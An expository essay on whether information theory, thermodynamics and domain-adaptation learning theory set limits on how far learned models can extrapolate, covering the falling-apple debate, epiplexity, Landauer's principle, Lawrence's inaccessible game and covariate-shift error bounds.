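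These calculations show a limit on what data contain, but people may use so little of it that a much better reasoner could infer much more. In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a world of unusually clever people who see stars flicker in a pattern. Over a month and a half, the flickers form a message of 4,194,304 bits. After years of work, people have two leading theories, one of which is that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Later messages support this theory, and after a few corrections its physics predicts them almost exactly.

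Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about anything uncorrelated with it. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

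The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that three frames fit far too many theories. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each billions of times harder. On video they fall straight down and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against attraction between masses. To explain the fall by gravity, a reasoner has to assume an object out of view that is about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple. It would be simpler to assume that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. General relativity implies that nobody could rule out the spaceship by watching an apple in a small room.

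titotal also argued that extra frames soon stop helping, since frame 21 adds little to the first 20. The post included a picture of an apple and one of some grass for readers to study, and later revealed that both were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

The data processing inequality can help judge this dispute. A reader commenting on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the version of titotal's post on the forum LessWrong, cited Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws of physics take about 500 bits to write down. By Fano's inequality, picking out one of 2⁵⁰⁰ equally likely laws with an error rate of ten percent requires at least 0.9 × 500 − 1 = 449 bits. A one-megabyte image can hold eight million bits, so the total number of bits does not rule out Yudkowsky's claim.

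A webcam video of a falling apple contains many bits, but practically no information about whether Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity is right. For a slowly falling apple near the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by about one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel of the image might cover a millimetre. Both theories therefore give almost exactly the same probability to any video of the fall. But general relativity predicts that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, and Newton's theory does not. A reasoner who gave the two theories equal weight before watching the apple would still have only an even chance of being right about Mercury.

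Any preference would have to come from the reasoner's assumptions. One commenter argued that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, to a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. titotal answered that this is hard to believe of a reasoner who has seen three pictures and knows none of the other physics that led Einstein to the theory. Another commenter pointed out that a full explanation of the video must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more bits than the laws do. A reasoner who prefers short explanations might therefore choose more complicated laws that shorten the rest of the description.

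titotal seems right about what three frames could establish. Yudkowsky's literal claim survives, because a reasoner can think of a hypothesis without any evidence for it, but titotal notes that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations. To use general relativity for predicting anything new, the superintelligence would need a reason to believe it, and the apple does not provide one.

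### Information that takes work to use

Yudkowsky's version of the theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power, enough to simulate every possible universe with simple laws. The data processing inequality also ignores how much computation is needed. Someone who knows the product of two large prime numbers has complete information about the two primes, but may need an impractically long calculation to find them. That calculation makes the information usable but adds no Shannon information, the kind that entropy and mutual information measure.

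The chess program AlphaZero started with the rules and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. The rules already determine which moves are best, so by Shannon's measure of information it learned almost nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses something important, and proposes a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

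The epiplexity of data is the length of the program that best describes them within a time limit *T*. Each program gives probabilities for possible data, and the best one minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to record the data using those probabilities. That average is the data's time-bounded entropy. Repeating patterns and random noise both have low epiplexity, because a short program predicts the pattern and no program predicts the noise. Data have high epiplexity when a long program can predict them much better than a short one. When a neural network is trained on the data, epiplexity is roughly the area between the curve of its prediction error during training and the curve's final level.

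Suppose a secure random-number generator turns a secret 256-bit key into a million bits of output. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish it from a million random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this. For real learners, limited computing power makes the practical limit stricter than the data processing inequality. More computing power brings a learner closer to the inequality's limit but cannot take it past that limit.

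The same applies to language models that learn from text written by other models. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that a model trained only on its own output can only lose information about a task, but that outside signals can add information. The writer Gwern (2025) gives the example of a person picking one output from 1,024, which adds at most ten bits. Gwern also thinks people overstate the importance of the data processing inequality, because a model's output can contain the results of useful computation.

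Finzi and colleagues tested whether epiplexity helps explain performance on new tasks. They trained language models on a large collection of chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out simply by tracking the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the model had to work out how the game could have reached it. Both formats contained the same games and the same Shannon information, but the second had higher epiplexity when the models had enough computing power. After further training, models from both formats did about equally well on chess puzzles, but those from the second were much better at judging which side was ahead, a task further from their original training.

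Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate small language model on each of five kinds of text, such as Wikipedia articles and computer code, and gave each model seven tests it had not been specifically trained for. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy at 0.88, though five data points are very few. They then used estimated epiplexity to choose training text for a larger model. Average accuracy rose from 42.2 to 43.3 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the best earlier method of choosing text.

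Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to it. Li (2026) built such a case in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*. Each training example was a string of 64 symbols, and only the last six contained clues to the task. One dataset had elaborate patterns in the other 58 symbols but useful clues in only 10 percent of examples. The other had simpler patterns and useful clues in 95 percent. A rough measure of learned structure was higher for the dataset with elaborate patterns in all three runs. When Li changed the background patterns and tested the models on the task, the dataset with more clues gave better results in two of the three. Li could tell which structure was relevant only because the experiment defined the task in advance,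 which nobody can do for a novel regime.

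## Does thermodynamics limit prediction?

A learner has to store the patterns it finds in something physical, such as the charge on a chip or the chemistry of a cell, and patterns take up memory even if they turn out to be irrelevant. If prediction required a minimum amount of energy, that would be a limit like the second law of thermodynamics. It would apply to every learner, and anyone could calculate it from a temperature.

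### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two boxes of gas at the same temperature. This demon lets fast molecules pass only to the right and slow ones only to the left. The right box heats up and the left box cools, so an engine could run on the temperature difference, apparently without any work being done to create it. Lawrence notes in the talk *Information and Intelligence* (2026) that Maxwell meant the demon to show that the second law of thermodynamics is statistical.

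Leo Szilard suggested in 1929 that the demon produces entropy when it measures a molecule. In 1961 Rolf Landauer placed the entropy increase at a later step, when the demon erases its records. The demon has to record which molecules are fast, and its finite memory eventually fills up, so it must erase old records to continue. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, zero and one, into a single state. The laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the difference between them has to pass into the surroundings as heat.

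Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Each bit the demon learns about the gas yields at most the same amount of work, so erasing its records takes at least as much energy as it gained.

Antoine Bérut, Eric Lutz and colleagues tested the principle in 2012, using a laser to hold a glass bead in water. The bead was two thousandths of a millimetre wide and could rest in either of two positions, which stood for zero and one. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the positions, pushed the bead to one side wherever it had started, and raised the barrier again. Fast erasure released more heat than the minimum of *kT* ln 2, but the average heat approached that limit as the team slowed the process. Single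 runs could fall below the limit because of random jolts from the water, but the average did not.

The limit is tiny by everyday standards. Erasing a terabyte requires at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift an apple 23 nanometres.

The philosopher John D. Norton argues that bringing information into thermodynamics complicates the analysis and contributes nothing. The bead experiment is good evidence for the amount of heat released in one procedure, but it can't settle whether information is the best way to explain that heat. If Norton is right, thermodynamics is even less likely to provide a law of extrapolation.

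### Useful and useless memory

Landauer's principle applies equally to all bits, whether or not they help to predict anything. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still et al., 2012) identifies an energy loss that depends on prediction. It considers a physical system at a fixed temperature that responds to a changing signal. One example is a molecule on the surface of a cell that changes shape with the amount of sugar outside. The signal changes in steps. Each change does work on the system, which then adjusts and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

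Two quantities describe what the system's state reveals just before the signal changes.

- Its memory is the mutual information between the state and the current signal.
- Its predictive power is the mutual information between the state and the next signal.

Still and colleagues proved that the average work wasted when the signal changes is

wasted work = *kT* × (memory − predictive power).

The formula measures information in natural units, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, of these units. The formula follows from the same exchange of information for work as in Maxwell's thought experiment. Each bit of information that a state carries about the current signal can be used to extract up to *kT* ln 2 of work. The state stays the same while the signal changes, so afterwards it carries only as much information about the new signal as it had predictive power, and the work that the rest of the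 information could have provided is lost.

Suppose the signal is zero or one with equal probability and keeps its value at each step nine times in ten, and the system's state matches it almost perfectly. The memory is about one bit and the predictive power is 0.53 bits, so each step wastes 0.47 bits' worth of work, or 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The waste would rise to the whole bit if each signal were an independent coin flip, and fall to zero if the signal never changed.

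This also gives a stricter version of Landauer's principle. Over a whole process, the heat released, divided by *kT*, is at least the information erased plus the total memory minus the total predictive power. A device that erases ten bits and holds a total of two nonpredictive bits during the process must therefore release at least 12 × *kT* ln 2 of heat. A device can reach Landauer's original limit only if its memory is fully predictive.

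The proof assumes that the system starts in equilibrium and doesn't influence the signal, but the signal can follow any random process. A system can satisfy the result without predicting anything. For example, a stone that ignores the signal keeps no memory of it and wastes no energy. The result matters most for molecular machines. One molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells, releases about 20 *kT*, which is the minimum energy lost to only 29 useless bits.

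This result is the closest that thermodynamics comes to a law of prediction, but it does not measure whether a forecast is right. Suppose the signal in the example starts to change value nine times in ten instead of keeping it. Anyone who still predicts "no change" will be wrong 90 percent of the time. The state still has 0.53 bits of predictive power, because someone who knew that the signal's behavior had changed could use the state to predict the opposite value. The formula therefore gives the same waste as before.

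### Heat from learning

A similar limit applies to learning a rule from examples. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) studies a single artificial neuron with many inputs, each plus or minus one. A fixed "teacher" neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. The learning neuron receives inputs together with the teacher's outputs and adjusts its own weights, which also fluctuate because of heat.

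Goldt and Seifert measured success by the mutual information between the neuron's answer and the correct one for a new input. They proved that this information is at most the entropy that any single weight produces during learning. A weight's entropy production is the heat it releases divided by *kT*, plus the change in its own entropy. For example, a neuron that is wrong on 10 percent of new inputs has learned 0.53 bits about the answer, so each weight must have produced at least that much entropy. The proof covers a neuron with one weight and the limit of very many weights.

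This first bound is loose in a large network because the weights keep releasing heat after the error has stopped falling. A second bound leaves out the heat needed to maintain a steady state. Three well-known learning algorithms reached an efficiency of at most about 20 percent when measured against this second bound.

A network must produce entropy to learn, but it can also produce a great deal of entropy without learning anything. If the learning rate of AdaTron, one of the three algorithms, is too high, its error rises towards 50 percent, the same as guessing, while the weights go on producing heat. Goldt and Seifert had earlier derived a similar inequality for a network that memorises random labels, which give no information about any new input. New inputs in the 2017 study come from the training distribution, so even the successful cases don't test extrapolation.

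The 2026 paper *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* shows that the limit on learning per joule depends on what counts as part of the learner. A reversible operation can copy any number of bits into a blank memory while releasing arbitrarily little heat. The minimum of *kT* ln 2 per bit applies only if the learner has to reuse its memory, or if the calculation includes the energy used to prepare the blank memory.

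The second is *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026), which derives a speed limit on training. Training moves a model from one spread of possible settings to another. The "entropy production" along the way is at least the square of the distance between the two spreads, so doubling the distance quadruples the minimum. Okanohara uses the term for a geometric cost and explicitly distinguishes it from heat. This cost limits how efficiently training can move the settings in a given time, but Okanohara says it does not directly determine how well the final model performs.

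### Engines that run on patterns

A machine that acts on a wrong prediction can lose energy as a direct result. *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2024) analyses an engine that extracts work by turning a predictable sequence of symbols into a random one. The engine needs a model of the sequence, and the work it yields depends on the probability the model gave to each symbol that arrives. If the symbols are zeros and ones, a symbol that was given probability *p* yields *kT* ln 2 × (1 + log₂ *p*). The yield is therefore *kT* ln 2 when *p* is 1, and a symbol with *p* below 1/2 uses up work. Choosing the engine that produces the most work is the same as choosing the model under which the data are most probable, which is a standard method in statistics.

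Suppose 90 percent of the symbols are ones and the engine's model is correct. The engine gains an average of 0.53 bits' worth of work per symbol. If the source changes so that 90 percent are zeros, the same engine loses an average of 2.0 bits' worth per symbol. The work lost to a failed extrapolation can be calculated exactly in joules here, but the calculation requires the new probabilities.

Boyd and colleagues did not test such a change. They trained engines with one, two or three memory states on up to 100 symbols from a random source with five states, and calculated their average yield on further symbols from the same source. With about 100 training symbols, the three-state engine came close to the best possible yield. With fewer than about 50, its expected loss was infinite because one of the symbols had never appeared in training while the engine was in one of its memory states. The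 model therefore gave that symbol a probability of zero in that state, although the source could still produce it.

With unlimited memory, an engine could store the whole training sequence. It would extract the most work possible during training but give every other sequence a probability of zero. Boyd and colleagues reduced this overfitting by counting the energy needed to set up the engine's model. The best model then behaves as if it had seen every symbol a little more often than it did, so no probability is zero. This protects against rare symbols from the same source, but gives no information about which symbols a different source would produce.

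### Equal bits, unequal reach

Two memories can take the same minimum energy to erase and still differ greatly in how far they predict. Suppose one device stores a table of how far a dropped ball has fallen after each hundredth of a second, up to one second. With 100 entries of ten bits each, the table takes 1,000 bits and is accurate to about half a centimetre. Another device stores a 1,000-bit program that calculates the distance from Galileo's law, half of *g* times the time squared, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The program can also calculate the distance at later times, which the table doesn't cover. Erasing either one at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

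For a fall of three seconds, the program gives 44 metres, while the table has no entry. But for a skydiver who has fallen for a minute, the program gives almost 18 kilometres, when air resistance limits the real distance to about three. A third device could store a program that follows Galileo's law for one second and then, like grue, switches to another rule. It could have the same 1,000 bits and the same minimum heat as the other two, and agree with them on every fall in the table.

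Sudo (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Learning*, proved a theorem about this kind of difference. Sudo defines the value of a memory as the extra work a device can extract in future tasks if it can read the memory, compared with the most it could extract without it. The definition averages over a stated distribution of future tasks, which may differ from the training tasks, and limits how much energy the device may use in advance.

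In the main example, the world contains two random bits, A and B, and a long list of other random bits. The device starts with a copy of A. Its future task will be to extract work from either A or B, with equal probability. The copy is worth *kT* ln 2 if the task uses A and nothing if it uses B, so the memory's value is half of *kT* ln 2. The device now copies the long list, one bit at a time. After *n* steps it has *n* more bits of true information about the world, but the memory's value is unchanged, because the other bits are independent of A and B and no task lets the device extract work from them.

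If we add a third, equally likely task that does use the list, each copied bit raises the average value by a third of *kT* ln 2. The copying and the energy it takes are unchanged, so whether the device learned anything useful depends on tasks it has not met yet. A bit can also be worth far more than *kT* ln 2. If a ten-bit key opens a gate to a large store of energy, and the device can't try enough keys at random to find the right one, the key can be worth almost the whole store.

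Sudo also limits how much the memory's average value can change when the mix of tasks changes. The change is at most the memory's largest value for any one task multiplied by the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move between tasks. With ten copied bits, the third task raises the average value by 3.2 bits' worth of work, and the bound is 3.3. The other thermodynamic results don't quantify the effect of a shift in conditions. But if all the new tasks differ from the old ones, the distance is always one, no matter how similar they are. The formula also requires specifying how the memory relates to each new task.

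Sudo states that the results are "not a theory of statistical generalization" and concern specially constructed devices rather than real learning systems. The same seems true of the field as a whole. Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy needed to record, keep and erase bits. Whether those bits apply under other conditions depends on how the conditions are related, which thermodynamics does not specify.

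### Lawrence's inaccessible game

Neil Lawrence hopes to get more than this out of thermodynamics. Entropy appeals to him partly because it leads to statements about what can't happen, and in the October talk he said that "Impossibilities are much more robust than predictions". His blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* compares superintelligence to perpetual motion and presents a mathematical model as a possible foundation for the comparison.

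*The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025) builds the model from four axioms. The first three come from work by John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster, who showed that any measure of lost information with certain natural properties must be a difference in entropy. The fourth, which is new, is that the system is isolated from all outside observers. With some further requirements, this means that the sum of the individual variables' entropies is constant.

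Two fair coins illustrate the idea. Each has an entropy of one bit, so their individual entropies add up to two bits. If the coins always match, their joint entropy is one bit and they share one bit of information. If they are independent, their joint entropy is two bits and they share no information. In both cases, the shared information and the joint entropy add up to two bits. Lawrence assumes that the system converts shared information into joint entropy as fast as the fixed total allows. Throughout this change, each coin would still look fair to someone watching it alone.

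From these assumptions, Lawrence derives equations of motion with a reversible part, like a swinging pendulum, and an irreversible part, like friction. The equations resemble GENERIC, an established physics framework for systems with both. For very large systems that meet certain conditions, keeping the total entropy fixed is equivalent to conserving energy. Landauer's principle then follows. Erasing one variable lowers its entropy, so the entropy of the other variables must rise by the same amount. Making the erasure permanent requires breaking correlations, which releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

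This result would be interesting even if it had no bearing on AI, because physicists usually go from thermodynamics to information and Lawrence goes the other way. He lists several gaps in the theory. He assumes a particular family of probability distributions without proving that the axioms require it. The match with GENERIC is also incomplete, because one of its conditions held in his tests only in symmetric cases. The natural starting point, where everything is shared and the joint entropy is zero, is impossible for ordinary coins, because two coins can't each be random if their joint outcome is certain. In *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2026) therefore starts from entangled quantum states, for which this is possible.

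Lawrence's claims about AI go much further than the mathematics. In a March talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that superintelligence would violate limits on the speed of learning, the size of memory, the energy needed for computing and the efficiency of any physical process. These limits are good reasons to reject self-improvement that is infinitely fast or uses no energy, but they still allow very large finite improvements. By Lawrence's own estimate, a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, his low figure for the brain, would need at least about 100 joules a year, while the brain uses about 600 million.

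One of these limits, the Cramér–Rao bound, is relevant to extrapolation. It requires the variance of an unbiased estimate to be at least one divided by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data depend on the quantity being estimated. Measurements of warm water have no Fisher information about a parameter that matters only for ice, so the bound adds little to the limit that mutual information already sets. The bound is also a theorem of statistics and does not depend on thermodynamics.

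The game has no training distribution, test distribution or measure of prediction error. These would be hard to add because the game assumes an isolated system, which exchanges no information with the outside, whereas a learned model takes in outside data and then has to handle outside cases that weren't in that data. In a January 2026 blog post, *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, Lawrence asked whether limits on the available laws, data and computing power could lead to a theorem that a perfect predictor is impossible, and answered, "I don't know".

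## How does the gap between training and test data bound the error?

Lawrence's game has no test distribution and no measure of prediction error. Learning theory has both, and its best-known result on changed conditions puts them into one inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to sort the email of a new user. They proved that for every filter in the hypothesis class,

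test error ≤ training error + gap + best joint error.

The training error is the filter's error rate on email from the training distribution. Any two rules in the hypothesis class disagree on some fraction of the current users' email and some fraction of the new user's. The gap is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of rules. The best joint error is the smallest total of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. It is large if the new user considers spam what the current users want to read, in which case no amount of the current users' email will produce a good filter.

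Suppose a filter misclassifies 2 percent of the current users' email, the gap is 5 percentage points, and the best joint error is 3 percent. The filter will then misclassify at most 10 percent of the new user's email.

The proof compares the filter with the rule with the lowest joint error. The filter's test error is at most that rule's test error plus the rate at which the two disagree on the new email. They disagree on the new email at most 5 percentage points more often than on the old email, and on the old email they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

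Estimating the gap doesn't require labels for the new user's email. A second classifier learns to tell the two collections apart, and the better it does, the larger the gap. The estimate needs a margin for sampling error, which depends on the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible labeling. With a VC dimension of ten and 100,000 emails from each collection, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 20 percentage points, which is already too much for a useful spam filter.

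The best joint error is a more serious problem because it depends on the test labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of bounds for changed distributions, and 16 of them include a term that nobody can estimate.

When the shift is large, the bound often gives no information. In the example of cats and dogs with a red pixel in the corner, one rule ignores the pixel and another swaps the two labels when the pixel is yellow. The rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel. The gap is therefore 100 percentage points, and the bound allows an error rate of 100 percent, although Aaronson and colleagues point out that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail this way.

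### Assumptions that are too weak

If the two extra terms, the gap and the best joint error, are both small, the bound shows that a learner can predict well on the test data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift, where the rule from input to outcome stays the same, cannot replace either condition. With covariate shift and only one of the two terms small, no learning method can guarantee a low test error, however many labeled training cases and unlabeled test cases it receives.

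The first construction has a small gap. Suppose the inputs are temperatures, and the hypothesis class contains every rule that answers yes below some cut-off and no above it. The training temperatures are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 degrees and so on, all labelled no. The test temperatures are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on. Two cut-off rules disagree only between their cut-offs, and that interval contains about equal shares of the training and test temperatures, so the gap is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no temperature occurs in both sets and so the labels can't conflict.

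A learner could receive exactly the same data in two worlds, one where every test answer is no and another where every test answer is yes. The error rates of any rule it produces add up to 100 percent across the two worlds, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

The second construction has a small best joint error but a large gap. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their correct answer is yes up to 0.85, no from 0.85 to 0.95, and yes above 0.95. All the test inputs lie above 0.95. The best cut-off for the training data is 0.85, which gives the wrong answer for only 5 percent of the training inputs but answers no for every test input. If the correct answer for the test inputs is also yes, the learner gets all of them wrong.

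A popular remedy is reweighting, which counts a training case more heavily if it resembles the test cases. Here it would move the cut-off to 1 and make every test prediction right. But if the right answer to every test case is "no", the original cut-off of 0.85 makes no errors and reweighting makes every prediction wrong. If the training and test points above 0.95 alternate, as in the first construction, both sets of test answers are consistent with covariate shift and with the same data. The best joint error is at most 10 percent for either set.

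Both constructions are contrived, since the right answer can change between neighbouring points, but they show a weakness in assuming covariate shift. The assumption is that identical inputs have identical labels. Two photographs are almost never identical, so this implies very little about new photographs without a further assumption about how the labels of different inputs are related.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes much stronger assumptions, including that some rule in a small known class makes no errors on the test distribution. Even then, the total amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, but most of it can be unlabeled test data, which is often cheap to collect.

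Another approach tries to remove the gap by training a network to represent the inputs so that training and test cases look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) proved that this can make some error unavoidable when the proportions of the labels differ between the two sets. Suppose half the training photos but 90 percent of the test photos show cats. If the two sets look exactly alike to the classifier, it must answer "cat" equally often in both, so its training and test error rates add up to at least 40 percent.

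### How much rarer is the problem in training?

The weight ratio is a more useful measure of the shift. Given an acceptable test error ε, it is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among all events with a test probability of at least ε. Aaronson and colleagues take this measure from earlier work by Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner.

Suppose 10 percent of the images that a driving system meets show snow, but only 0.1 percent of its training images do. The ratio of snow's training share to its test share is 0.01. If the system is wrong on every snowy image and right on all others, its test error is 10 percent, but its training error is only 0.1 percent and is easy to miss. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one snowy image, a training set needs 29 images if snow is as common as at test time, and about 3,000 if it is a hundred times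 rarer.

Aaronson and colleagues prove that the same factor applies to a standard guarantee in learning theory. If the true rule is in the hypothesis class and stays the same, the number of examples that suffices grows in proportion to one divided by the weight ratio, apart from a logarithmic factor. A ratio of 0.01 raises that number about 100-fold. If snow never occurs in training, the ratio is zero and the guarantee fails no matter how much data there is.

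Reweighting has the same limit. Each snowy training image would need a weight of about 100, so in a set of 10,000 images, about ten would represent a tenth of the test distribution. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such estimates vary widely from sample to sample, and that reweighting is impossible where the training data do not cover the test distribution, as is typical in problems with many input variables.

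This result comes closer to a law than the earlier bound because it links a particular shift in the data to a particular increase in error. But it describes the worst case, so the actual error can be smaller. For example, a system trained without images of snow may still recognise a stop sign in a snowy scene.

### Thin coverage

A single ratio can also hide how coverage varies from place to place. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, instead compare the share of training cases with the share of test cases in a small neighbourhood around each test point, as the neighbourhood's radius *r* shrinks. If the training share is always at least some constant times *r*^γ times the test share, the pair of distributions has a transfer exponent of γ.

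For example, suppose the test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, while the density of training inputs at x is proportional to |x|^γ. If γ = 0, the training inputs are spread evenly too. If γ = 3, the training density falls to zero at 0, and halving the distance from 0 cuts it to an eighth. The exponent is infinite if some test inputs lie outside the training support, and also if both distributions are bell curves with centres far enough apart.

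Kpotufe and Martinet assume that the probability of each label changes gradually with the input, which rules out the alternating answers of the impossibility theorems. They derive the minimax error and show that a simple vote among the nearest examples achieves it up to a constant factor. With one input variable, a limit on how steeply the label probabilities change, and no further assumption about noise, the error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks like *n* to the power −1/(3 + γ), where *n* is the number of training examples. Halving this excess error takes 8 times as much data when γ is 0, and 64 times as much when γ is 3.

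The same result shows how many labeled examples from the test distribution the training data can replace. Ignoring constant factors, a million training examples can replace about a million labeled test examples when γ = 0 and about a thousand when γ = 3. When γ is infinite, they can replace almost none. Unlabeled test data do not improve these rates, because the minimum error holds even for a learner given both input distributions exactly. Ben-David and Urner found unlabeled data useful, but in their problem the correct rule was known to belong to a small class.

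The transfer exponent depends on the direction of transfer, unlike the gap in the spam example. If the training inputs fill a cube and the test inputs lie on a flat sheet through it, the exponent is 1 and learning works. Swapping the two sets of inputs makes the exponent infinite. Common measures of the gap are large in both directions, so bounds based on them give no useful guarantee even for training on the cube and testing on the sheet.

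In 2026 two papers extended this theory to inputs without an upper limit, such as incomes or rainfall, for which the transfer exponent can be infinite even when learning is possible. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) replaces the transfer exponent with an index of coverage. The index is the largest power γ for which the average of 1/*p*^γ over the test distribution is finite, where *p* is the density of the training inputs. It is low if many test cases fall where training data are scarce.

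With training data alone, the squared error shrinks as *n* to the power −*a*, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent *a* is the smaller of two numbers, the coverage index and a number that depends on the smoothness of the function. If the training and test inputs both follow exponential distributions, but test inputs are five times as large on average, the coverage index is 1/5. For a function of one input with a limited slope, the smoothness number is 2/3, so the coverage index sets the exponent, and halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. Without the shift, it would take about 2.8 times as much.

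In this example, a relatively small amount of test data greatly reduces the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million training measurements alone give a squared error of about 0.06. Ten thousand measurements from the test distribution give 0.002 on their own and 0.0015 when combined with the training data.

Zamolodtchikov's theory covers only a limited range of smoothness. *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) shows that additional bounded derivatives cannot fully make up for poor coverage, even in the easier task of estimating an average outcome over the test distribution. With good coverage and a smooth enough function, the squared error shrinks like 1/*n*. When a similar measure of coverage γ is below 1, no method can guarantee a rate much better than 1/*n*^γ, however many bounded derivatives the function has, because the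 function can still have a bump in a region that the training data barely reach. The theorem does not apply to stronger kinds of smoothness, like that of the formula for the aircraft wing.

### Only some features matter

All these measures compare the distributions of whole inputs, so a change in an irrelevant detail can make them useless. For the photos with the red pixel, the weight ratio is zero. Aaronson and colleagues solve this by comparing only the features that matter.

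They consider rules that depend on at most *k* of *n* features, and call such rules sparse. Suppose the true rule is sparse and the learner finds a sparse rule that fits all *m* training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule has an error of at most ε on the test distribution, provided that

*m* ≥ *C* × (*V* + *k* log *n*)/ε × log(1/(δε)).

Here *V* is the VC dimension of the rules available for any fixed choice of *k* features, and *C* is a constant. The guarantee holds for every test distribution in which the features used by the true rule, the learned rule or both have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features may change in any way, even if no test input could have occurred in training.

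Whether the two rules agree on a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same distribution in training and at test time, the rules disagree equally often in both. An ordinary guarantee for the training distribution therefore also holds, unchanged, for the test distribution.

The term *k* log *n* accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it stays small even with many features. For rules that use three features, it is about 21 when there are a thousand features to choose from and 41 when there are a million.

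The features used by the learned rule, as well as those used by the true rule, must have the same distribution in the training and test data. Suppose the true answer is *x*₁, which is either 0 or 1, and a second feature *x*₂ is 0 in every training example. The rule "*x*₁ XOR *x*₂" answers 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. It fits the training data perfectly, but if *x*₂ is always 1 at test time, every answer is wrong. This is consistent with the theorem because the learned rule uses *x*₂, whose distribution has changed.

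A learner restricted to one feature would have chosen *x*₁ and been right. But if the true rule were "*x*₁ XOR *x*₂", the training data would be identical and the same learner would be wrong every time. The preference for fewer features is an inductive bias, like the preference for green over grue.

If the relevant features match only partly, the bound again depends on the weight ratio, but Aaronson and colleagues now calculate it from those features alone. A ratio of 0.01 again means about 100 times more data. The guarantee is weaker with noisy labels, when the test error is at most (*b* + *j*)/*r* + ε, where *b* is the lowest training error in the class, *j* is the best joint error and *r* is a lower limit on the weight ratio. If *b* is 2 percent and *j* is 5 percent, the bound is 7 percent plus ε when the relevant features match fully, but 70 percent plus ε when *r* is 0.1. Calculating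 *j* also requires test labels again.

What counts as a feature depends on how the data was recorded. If a camera stored mixtures of colours instead of separate ones, a rule that used one feature before might now use several. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, whatever the weights are. For the classes they study, the data this version requires can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, rather than to its logarithm as in the first version. Neither version includes an efficient method for finding the relevant features or sums, which they leave as an open problem.

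They also tried the idea on census data from 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They trained a model on four fifths of the Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on the remaining Californians and on the Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 available columns of data the model used. The accuracy figures are averages over the two income groups.

| Columns used | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
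|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 536 | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

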